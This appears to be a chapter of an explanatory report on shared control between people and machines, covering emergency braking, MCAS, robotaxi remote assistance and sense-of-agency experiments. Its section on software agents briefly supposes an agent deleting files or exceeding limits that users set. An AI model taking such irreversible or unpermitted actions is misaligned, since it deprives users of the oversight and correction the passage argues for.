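In Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, a driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. This time the computer first infers the driver's intention to change lanes, for example from frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the next lane is clear. If it is not, the computer can give a warning, apply *soft protection*, or apply *hard protection*. Soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer but lets the driver push through, much like the torque on a shared wheel. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it.

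The table assumes that the computer recognises the driver's intention with probability 0.9 and the danger with probability 0.95, and that it wrongly detects danger in one safe lane change in 1,000. It also assumes that drivers abandon the lane change after 80% of warnings and 90% of soft interventions.

| Response | Accidents prevented | Needless interventions per 100,000 safe lane changes | Effect of a needless intervention |
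|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 68% | 90 | Annoys the driver |
| Soft protection | 77% | 90 | Driver has to push harder |
| Hard protection | 86% | 90 | Driver cannot make a safe lane change |

Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but the model understates its risk. If a driver swerves into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian the computer has not detected, ignoring the driver's steering could kill someone, but the model treats this as no worse than a missed chance to change lanes.

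Inagaki and Sheridan also point out that no single threshold for "danger" will suit all drivers, because they differ in skill and in how they perceive risk. They report simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai in which the computer never made a mistake. Warnings prevented fewer accidents than automatic action because some drivers disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning.

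Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but not one that stops them from doing what they want. They see soft protection as one solution, because it lets the driver take back authority when necessary. Drivers would probably be even less willing to accept hard protection from a computer that was sometimes wrong.

Carmakers are now extending automatic intervention from braking to other manoeuvres. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) describes Automatic Collision Evasion, a feature that can intervene while the driver is driving manually. If such a system steers, a false detection could be more serious than in one that only brakes, because a needless swerve might put the car in the path of other traffic.

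### Emergency braking on the road

Automatic emergency braking has the largest record of any of these systems. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), from a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA called PARTS, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic braking rear-ended other vehicles 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for the 2015–2017 models to 52% for the 2021–2023 models.

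This is well below the 94% in the worked example. In some real crashes, the car was going too fast to stop or its sensors detected the obstacle too late, as in Philadelphia. The braking systems were also less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck, though the samples were small. The reduction was only 9% for crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles.

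Every car with automatic braking in the PARTS study also had a collision warning, so the study cannot separate the two effects. Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes an older study that compared warnings alone with warnings combined with automatic braking. Warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27%, while the combination reduced them by half. In the formulas, this would put *h* at a little over 0.5, but the comparison is rough because the two groups of cars differed in other ways.

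Large trucks are a counterexample. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that warnings and automatic braking each prevented around 40% of trucks' rear-end crashes. In the crashes that still happened, each system cut speed by more than half before impact, according to IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too*. Truck drivers, as professionals, may heed warnings more reliably than other drivers, though the study does not establish that this is the reason. That explanation would fit Inagaki's point that the right design depends on the operator.

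The evidence on steering is weaker. PARTS found that lane-departure warnings alone reduced crashes in which a single vehicle left the road by 2% (uncertainty range −1% to 5%), which was not statistically significant. Warnings combined with automatic steering corrections reduced them by 5% (3% to 8%). The ranges overlap, so the corrections may add little.

These small figures also depend heavily on statistical adjustment. PARTS compared the number of relevant crashes with the number in which the same kinds of car were hit from behind, a measure of how much they were on the road. Before adjustment, cars with steering corrections had 32% fewer road-departure crashes than cars with no lane system. The reduction shrank to 5% after PARTS allowed for other differences, such as the cars' age.

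PARTS also had no record of whether drivers had left the systems on. Mueller cites an inspection of more than 2,000 cars at dealerships, in which automatic braking was on in 93%. Among cars with lane-departure warnings but no steering corrections, only 57% had the warnings on. A single warning may be less intrusive than a single braking intervention, but drivers are more likely to switch warnings off if they occur often.

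Needless braking is also a problem. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints that Honda CR-Vs and Accords had braked for no reason. Of these, 31 alleged a crash and 50 alleged an injury. Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. A separate NHTSA investigation covered about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, with 106 complaints, three crashes and eight injuries.

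About one in 42 of the CR-V and Accord complaints alleged a crash, far more than the one in 530 at which braking would lose its advantage in the example. But drivers are much more likely to complain about a crash than about a harmless jolt, so the true proportion of needless brakings that cause a crash must be lower than one in 42. Working out how much lower would require a count of all needless brakings.

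US regulators have judged the benefit of automatic braking worth the risk. A 2024 rule requires nearly all new light vehicles to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). The deadline is September 2029, but NHTSA wants to extend it to 2031.

### Aircraft that rescue their pilots

In 2014, the US Air Force began using automatic ground-collision avoidance on F-16s. The system pulls the aircraft up if the pilot does not respond to its warning, and it has since saved more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived towards the ground. An instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio to recover, but the student could not respond. The system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, and the student woke up and took back the controls.

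Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened too early would itself be a danger. The designers' first priority was to avoid doing harm, their second was to avoid impeding the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore intervenes only after a pilot would normally have pulled up, and the pilot can still override the recovery. Its task is easier than that of a car's braking system because the ground does not move and the computer has a map of it.

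Emergency autoland systems land light aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can activate Garmin's version by pressing a button, or it can activate itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, announces its plans over the radio, lands and stops the engines. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system engaged by itself. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and could still fly, but they chose to leave it on, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver. One landing is little evidence of reliability, but it shows that a machine's authority to take control can be compatible with the pilots' final authority to take it back when there is time.

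### MCAS and repeated false interventions

MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX, also acted without a command from the pilots. When they were flying manually and the nose rose too steeply relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure this angle, although the aircraft had two.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to nine seconds at a time. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds after they released them. The captain counteracted it more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

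Formally, the pilots had final authority throughout. They could counteract each movement of the tailplane, and two switches would have cut the power to its motor. A different crew had used those switches the day before, on the same aircraft with the same fault, and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the crew of flight 610 had to work out what was happening while they struggled to control the aircraft and several alarms went off.

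In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches to cut power to the tailplane's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but they still could not regain control. With the power off, they had to move the tailplane by turning a wheel by hand, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel. All 157 people aboard died.

Inagaki and Sheridan's model covers one episode at a time, so it leaves out the repeated false activations that made MCAS so dangerous. With a faulty sensor, one false activation was almost certain to be followed by another, whereas 20 in a row would be practically impossible if each activation had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being false. Each needless intervention also did far more harm than a car braking for no reason, because it left the pilots in a worse position to deal with the next.

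Since Boeing's redesign, MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer move the tailplane further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

### When the human overrides the machine

In Banik and Hovakimyan's model of cost-based switching, a human who tries to override the machine either succeeds or fails. Real overrides can also happen by accident, or leave the human and the machine acting against each other.

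In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally put the automation into go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. Inagaki describes how the pilot pushed forward on the controls to continue the landing without following the procedure to cancel the mode. The pilot knew which mode was on and was clearly trying to override it, but the autopilot treated the force as a disturbance rather than an override. It worked harder to raise the nose, so the pilot pushed harder. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

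The opposite problem may have occurred in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit. At the junction where the street ends and traffic must turn right, the car went straight on at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

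The car's data show that an override took place but not whether the driver meant it. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver also claimed to have passed out, but that the driver's phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The NTSB's preliminary report says that the board has yet to determine the probable cause, although The Next Web's article says the NTSB found that the driver caused the crash.

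An override should be deliberate, but a pedal's position is poor evidence that it is. Drivers press the accelerator on purpose when an automated car hesitates, but an unconscious driver's foot could also press it, as could a driver trying to brake. In December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas over sudden acceleration. It concluded that driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, likely caused the reported incidents, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*.

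A car could require further evidence that the driver intends a command before carrying it out. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems, requires a minimum steering force and duration to prevent accidental overrides, and takes account of whether the driver seems attentive. A similar rule for the accelerator might limit the car's speed when the driver demands full power towards the end of a street, unless the driver presses the pedal a second time. This form of soft protection would delay a driver who needed full power to get out of the way of a lorry, so the limit would have to apply only where the car had strong evidence of danger ahead.

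An override must also be possible, which requires more than a switch. The pilot at Nagoya used an input that the system did not accept, and the Ethiopian crew lacked the strength to complete the override by hand after using the switches. In Katy, the override was perhaps too easy. Designers have to make the same control easy to use in an emergency and hard to use by mistake, so checking the driver's attention may work better than making the pedal stiffer.

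Finally, an override should be *visible* to the person who makes it. Pressing the accelerator in many Level 2 cars overrides the automatic speed control but leaves the automatic steering on. The driver may then believe that the car will still brake for a junction, when only the driver's foot controls the speed. The NTSB has not said whether the Tesla was still steering itself or what its display showed. A clear message that the car would no longer brake might help a driver who had pressed the pedal by mistake. It could not help a driver who had passed out. Protecting the people in the house from that driver would require a car designed to ignore the pedal.

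## Supervising from a distance: remote operators, fleets and software agents

Unlike a car with a distracted driver, a robotaxi has no driver on board to take the wheel. When it meets something it cannot handle, someone in another building has to help over a mobile network. Distance delays every exchange, and the car may have to wait because the same person may be serving dozens of others.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

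In *remote driving*, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates while watching video from the vehicle, so the control loop runs over the network. In *remote assistance*, the person helps only with perceiving and choosing, by giving information or advice. The vehicle's software decides whether and how to act on it, and the control loop stays within the vehicle.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and six other companies described their remote staff's authority in letters to US Senator Edward Markey.

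| Company | What remote staff may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Cannot steer, brake or accelerate |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve the car's proposal | Car may reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Car proceeds only if it detects no danger |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Car overrides input that creates a risk |
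| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path or, as a last resort, drive it | Can take control only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths | Car may refuse |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, and suggest paths on request | Car decides whether and how to follow them |

Only Tesla lets its remote staff drive its cars. Waymo's closest equivalent is a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. In February 2026, Waymo said nobody had ever used it outside training.

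A remote adviser with no authority to steer a car can still determine what it does. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

The companies all say that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites the school bus as a reason to doubt this. A car can reject advice only because of something it has detected. It may reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer to a question it could not settle itself.

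### How delay reduces control

Waymo gives its typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. May Mobility's worst one-way delay is 500 milliseconds. A remote driver would face the one-way delay twice, once while the picture travels from the vehicle and again while the command travels back. Neither company uses remote driving, but the table shows what these delays would mean if they did.

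| Delay each way | Total delay | Distance at 10 mph (16 km/h) | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 0.3 s | 1.3 m | 8.3 m |
| 250 ms | 0.5 s | 2.2 m | 13.9 m |
| 500 ms | 1 s | 4.5 m | 27.8 m |

The operator's reaction time adds to the network delay. If the operator takes one second to react and the total network delay is 0.3 seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 36 metres before it responds to a new hazard. Tesla's speed limit for remote driving keeps these distances short.

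Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Remote assistance can work with longer delays because the car keeps avoiding collisions while it waits for advice. Network delay is only a small part of that wait. Waymo says a complete exchange, including the remote agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If the connection fails, the companies' cars are supposed to stop or pull over, much as a Level 3 car does when its driver fails to respond.

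### Waiting for a delayed pilot

An aircraft cannot stop and wait for advice. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) considers an unmanned aircraft flying at 55 metres per second with a round-trip delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds, during which it travels 11 to 550 metres. If another aircraft approaches head-on at 100 metres per second, the gap between them can shrink by 1,550 metres during the longest delay.

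The unmanned aircraft has an onboard system that can avoid other traffic by itself. The pilot has little influence if this system acts whenever a command is missing, but the aircraft may collide if the system always waits for one. Tabassum and Bai therefore add a separate program that sets how long the system waits.

The first step takes place before the flight. A computer sorts possible encounters by the two aircraft's relative position, speed and direction, and compares waiting with evading in each. Evading scores 0. Waiting one more second scores

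1 − (the smaller of 1,220/*m* and 122/*v*)

where *m* is how far apart the aircraft will pass horizontally, and *v* is their vertical separation, both in metres. Suppose they will pass 610 metres apart. With 244 metres of vertical separation, waiting scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it is better than evading. With only 61 metres, it scores 1 − 2 = −1. The computer also takes account of later scores, weighted by how likely the other aircraft is to turn, climb or change speed.

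The computer uses this to estimate and map how long the aircraft can wait in each situation before it loses safe separation. These waiting times range from 1 to 40 seconds, and most are between 5 and 10.

During flight, the program looks up the current situation. If no command has arrived, the aircraft holds its course as long as the map allows at least four seconds and a separate check predicts no loss of separation. If either condition fails, the onboard system takes over.

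When a late command arrives, the program checks whether it is still safe. If so, the aircraft carries it out. If not, the program looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, then one in the same plane, and finally any safe manoeuvre. For example, if the pilot ordered a gentle left turn that would now come too late, the aircraft might turn left more sharply. This stays closer to the pilot's intention than averaging the pilot's command with the program's would.

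Tabassum and Bai ran 10,000 simulated encounters with a computer model of a pilot. When delays varied, the onboard system took over for lack of a command 87,153 times, and the waiting map reduced this to 10,278. The aircraft also received 16% more pilot commands, and no encounter led to a near mid-air collision. When a late command was unsafe, the program found a safe manoeuvre in the pilot's chosen direction 84% of the time.

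The effect on safe separation is less clear. According to the paper's text, separation was lost in the fewest encounters with the waiting map and varying delays, but its table shows a slightly higher risk for that combination than without the map. Both could be true if the losses were fewer but lasted longer, because the risk figure counts moments rather than encounters.

The method clearly gave the simulated pilot more influence, but the study does not show that this improved the flying. The aircraft strayed about equally far from their planned routes with and without the map. As in Electric Elves, whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how often the human would make the better decision, which the simulations did not measure.

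### One operator, many machines

Researchers use a measure called *fan-out* to estimate how many machines one person can serve:

machines per operator = unattended running time / attention time per intervention + 1

If each machine runs for 20 minutes before it needs help and each intervention takes 2 minutes, the result is 20/2 + 1 = 11 machines. While the first machine runs unattended, the operator can help the ten others in turn and return to the first just as it needs help again.

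This is an upper limit, since it leaves the operator no free time. The two minutes must also include the time needed to understand each new situation.

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. If all the cars were on the road, the formula would require each to run unattended for at least 42 times as long as an average request takes, which is 14 minutes for a 20-second request. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. But all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how much spare capacity the companies have.

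The formula works only if requests are spread out. If all 11 machines in the example need help at the same moment, the last waits 20 minutes and the average wait is 10 minutes. A shared problem can also make each machine need help more often. If the time each machine can run unattended falls from 20 minutes to 4, one operator can serve only three machines, so the 11 machines need four operators.

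### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that they should proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

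The cars had coped well at first. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that more of them reached dark junctions and requested checks as the outage continued into the evening. The checks seemed sensible for one car but became a problem when many cars needed them at once. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, points out that a remote assistant may need to move one car before another can leave, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

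City dispatchers also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the two are connected because the software determined when the cars would request help. Waymo could have employed more people to handle such a surge, but most of the extra staff would have had little to do on ordinary days. Instead, it gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

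That should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes a human check. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often the agents' answers had prevented a mistake, and Waymo has not published that figure.

Under rules California approved in April 2026, autonomous vehicle companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also order a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes. A company therefore needs a way to command many cars at once, because handling requests one at a time could take far longer.

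### Who could stop a car in a closed work zone

During the power cut, the cars detected when they needed help and requested it. The problem is harder when a car makes a mistake without detecting it.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said repeated entries into work zones made the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway service in other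 states.

Similar incidents had already led Waymo to recall 3,871 vehicles in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past signs announcing closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the work zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

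Several parties could in principle have intervened in such cases, but each needed different information and could act at a different speed.

| Who | Possible intervention | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| The car's software | Slow down, stop or request help | It had to recognise the closure and give it enough priority |
| A remote assistant | Advise the car | Waymo's agents normally wait for a request |
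| Police at the scene | Slow or block the car | They had to be there and accept the danger |
| Waymo's managers | Keep cars away from known closures, or off freeways altogether | They had to know about the closure or learn from earlier incidents |
| The DMV | Withdraw permission to use freeways | It acted six days after the November closure incident |

Waymo told Markey that its agents do not watch cars for moments when they should intervene. This spares them from having to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. But a car that has not recognised a closure may never request the help it needs.

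Even if a car promptly asks a remote assistant for help, the answer might come too late. At 105 km/h, the car travels about 146 metres during a five-second wait. The assistant could help it leave a work zone, but could keep it from entering one only if the car asked well in advance or slowed down while waiting.

The June recall changed remote assistance as well as the software. Waymo gave its staff "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that had already entered a freeway work zone, and took steps to identify planned closures in advance. The recall report does not explain what the new capability lets staff do. News reports of the November incidents do not say whether the cars requested help or how any agent responded, so there is no basis for blaming the remote staff.

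*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of a police officer on Interstate 280 swerving in front of a Waymo car to make it slow down. The officer had no access to the car's controls but could influence its behaviour by becoming an obstacle it had to avoid.

Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If they stay alert, they can see an unexpected closure and steer away without waiting for a request from the car.

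### When software agents should ask

A software agent, such as an assistant that sends emails and changes a calendar, can also work while its supervisor is elsewhere. In *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, Simões-Marques (2026) describes an "open-loop gap", in which an agent makes perhaps hundreds of decisions before a person sees any result. The person has set the goal but gets no feedback in time to correct the work.

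*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such agents use an adapted form of transfer-of-control strategies, the planned sequences of handoffs used in Electric Elves. An agent would choose between acting, asking for information, asking for permission and handing the task back. Besides decision quality and delay, the choice would depend on how uncertain an action's result is, whether anyone can undo it, and what the agent has permission to do.

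A simple version of the rule is to ask when

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

Suppose an agent makes a mistake 2% of the time, and asking takes a minute of the user's attention. If a wrongly moved appointment takes five minutes to fix, the expected loss from acting is 0.1 minutes, less than the minute it takes to ask, so the agent should go ahead. If it might delete files that would take ten hours to recreate, the expected loss is 12 minutes, so it should ask. This rule leaves out the harm from waiting, but a software agent, unlike an aircraft, can usually pause without making anything worse.

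The faster an agent acts, the harder it is to correct once it has started. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 150 actions while its user spends five minutes in a meeting. The user could not veto each action in time, so the agent has to get permission before any step that matters. It also has to keep track of actions already under way, because stopping halfway through a set of changes might be worse than finishing or undoing them.

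Approving every step of a long task is slow. If a task has 200 steps and the user spends 30 seconds approving each, the approvals take an hour and forty minutes. Simões-Marques suggests checkpoints at which the agent presents its planned sub-goals before carrying them out. Five two-minute checkpoints would take ten minutes. But a person can approve a sensible sub-goal without noticing a harmful step within it, so irreversible steps may still need separate approval.

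Users can also set limits in advance. They might let an agent draft any email but send only those addressed to colleagues, or let it move routine appointments but not cancel important ones. Mirsky and colleagues stress that an agent should not treat greater independence as a reason to exceed such limits.

An agent that returns a task to its user must do more than report that it has stopped. If it has invited four people to a meeting but failed to book a room, the user needs to know who has accepted and what the agent has promised them. Mirsky and colleagues therefore recommend that the system keep a record of responsibilities and unfinished commitments alongside the work itself. They also warn that passing a problem to a person does no good if that person lacks the time, context or expertise to deal with it.

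## Feeling in control, being in control and being held responsible

A person who takes back a task from a machine may feel in control without being able to change the outcome, or may be held responsible for an outcome they could hardly influence. Drivers in the study by Maggi and colleagues, for example, felt mostly in charge no matter how strongly the car assisted them.

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action and its effects the *sense of agency*. It differs from agency in the engineering sense, which means effective control. Some researchers suspect that losing the sense of agency contributes to the out-of-the-loop problem. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews experiments in which people paid less attention to events outside their control and remembered them less well. Their brains also responded less strongly to the results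 of an action when they felt less agency over it.

### Ratings and intentional binding

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt they had, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. But people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to give each one a different rating, even if they felt the same in all of them.

*Intentional binding* is an indirect measure that Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. Participants watched a clock hand and pressed a key, which produced a tone 250 milliseconds later. They reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or heard the tone. They judged the key press to be later, and the tone earlier, than when either event happened alone. For example, if the press seems 15 milliseconds late and the tone 45 milliseconds early, the 250-millisecond interval seems to last only 190 milliseconds.

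The shortening disappeared when the movement was involuntary, so researchers took the effect as a sign that people felt they had caused the tone. In a simpler version, participants estimate the interval, and a shorter estimate is taken to indicate a stronger sense of agency. People have less reason to bias their answers about time than their answers about control.

### An autopilot with four levels of automation

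Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures to test how automation affects the sense of agency. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated aircraft on a fixed route. When another aircraft appeared in the way, a red circle marked it, and the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it.

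| Level of automation | What the participant did | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Chose the heading, entered it and engaged it | Detected the conflict |
| Second | Entered the heading and engaged it | Detected the conflict and chose the heading |
| Third | Engaged the heading | Detected the conflict, chose the heading and entered it |
| Full | Watched | Everything |

A green light and a short sound showed that the command had taken effect. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants then estimated the delay between pressing the button and seeing the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They each completed nine trials per level, three for each delay, with the levels in random order. After each set of nine, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

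With each step up in automation, the delay seemed longer and the ratings were lower, and these differences were all statistically significant. The correlation between each participant's ratings and interval estimates across the four levels averaged −0.84, so people gave longer estimates at the levels where they felt less like the cause. Berberian and colleagues concluded that binding is a useful measure of the sense of agency in complex tasks, and that choosing and preparing an action contribute to that sense, as does carrying it out.

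The study had only thirteen participants, and each gave only three estimates for each combination of delay and automation level. The results were still statistically significant, but small studies often overstate the size of an effect. Experienced pilots, who are used to delegating work to an autopilot, might also respond differently.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is calculated from only four pairs of numbers per person. Suppose a person's ratings fall from 3 to 2, 1 and 0 as automation increases, while their interval estimates rise from 1.2 seconds to 1.3, 1.4 and 1.9. The correlation is −0.91, and it would be the same if automation affected the two measures for unrelated reasons. A better test would compare the two measures within a single level of automation, where the participant's role does not change.

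Participants at the full level had no button to press, so they timed the delay from the green light and sound instead. This different starting point may explain part of the difference between that level and the others. It cannot explain the differences between the three lower levels, which all ended with the same button press. However, participants at those levels had been busy to different degrees just before the press, which might affect how long a delay seems.

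Automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. This is odd, because other studies have found that binding is weaker over longer intervals. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window that depends on how quickly people expect a system to respond. They compare this with how rats learn to avoid a food that makes them ill, which they do most easily when the illness follows after a normal digestive delay. If they are right, the window might be much shorter for a car than for an aircraft shown on a navigation display. Their result is therefore weak evidence about steering, where the car responds within a fraction of a second.

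### Whether binding measures agency at all

Researchers also dispute how much binding depends on intention. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012), Marc Buehner found that the time between a mechanical cause and its effect also seemed shorter. This supports the view that people perceive two events as closer together when they believe one caused the other, whether or not a person acted.

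Later results leave the question open. Shiloh, White and Buehner, in *The Role of Causality in Temporal Binding*, compared intentional with mechanical causes in 30 people and reported an "intentional boost", an added effect of intention beyond that of causation. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* counters that any effect of intention researchers have found has been rather small, and that some of the older experiments had flawed methods. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) similarly argues that the conditions in earlier studies differed in ways other than intention that could have compressed perceived time.

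A virtual-reality experiment from 2019 found equally strong binding with and without an intentional action. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) repeated it in *Intentional binding* because they saw problems in its results. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) reports another virtual-reality experiment, in which delays of 400 and 600 milliseconds seemed more compressed after passive movements than after active ones, the opposite of what intentional binding predicts.

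Binding can also weaken as people gain control. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) found that binding weakened as people learned a task, even though practice teaches people which actions work and so gives them more control over the result. Ratings of agency, by contrast, are usually higher when people perform better.

Even if the interval estimates in the aircraft experiment measured only perceived causation, they would still suggest that participants saw themselves as less of a cause when the computer did more. But the ratings had already established this view of themselves, and the participants were right. The estimates cannot serve as independent evidence of a feeling of control until researchers agree on what produces them.

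### Feeling more control while having less

Automation can also strengthen the sense of agency. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, participants used the left and right arrow keys to move a dot into a square as quickly as possible. The dot responded to every key press in one condition, while in the other the computer secretly ignored any press that would have moved the dot away from the square. Participants did better with this help and reported feeling more in control, particularly when a delay in the dot's response made the task hard.

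They had less control by any engineering definition, because the computer discarded some of their commands. Someone pressing both keys at random would also have reached the square. People apparently judged their control partly by whether the dot went where they wanted. Pagliari and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which the feeling remained even after the researchers told participants that the assistance had improved their performance.

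This seems to contradict the results from the aircraft task, but participants in that task had less and less to do, while those moving the dot stayed busy throughout. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda and colleagues, 2021) helps to reconcile the two results. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while a computer did a varying share of the work. According to a summary in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), the sense of agency rose with low and medium levels of automation but fell when the computer's share exceeded 90%, although performance kept improving. By then, participants could no longer attribute the good performance to themselves.

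A designer could therefore keep drivers feeling in control by leaving them a small part of the steering and quietly correcting the rest. Pagliari and colleagues note that such illusions raise ethical problems, which designers have to weigh against the benefit of keeping an operator engaged. There is also a practical risk, because a driver whose car silently corrects poor steering may not discover that it is poor until the correction stops.

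### Announcing the machine's next action

A more honest approach is to tell the operator what the machine is about to do. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) tested this in two experiments with an aircraft supervision task. Before the automatic system acted, participants received a message stating its next action. The messages made participants more willing to accept the system's behaviour and improved their performance. They also increased participants' sense of control, although the system was making the decisions.

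An earlier experiment found no such benefit. In *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012) had participants play a video game in which they guided a partly automatic robot around obstacles by changing its speed and direction. The researchers varied the participant's share of authority (30%, 50% or 70%), the delay before the robot acted on a command (400 or 1,000 milliseconds), and whether a display showed the automation's commands. People felt more in control when they had more authority and when they performed well. Neither the delay nor the display affected how much control they felt.

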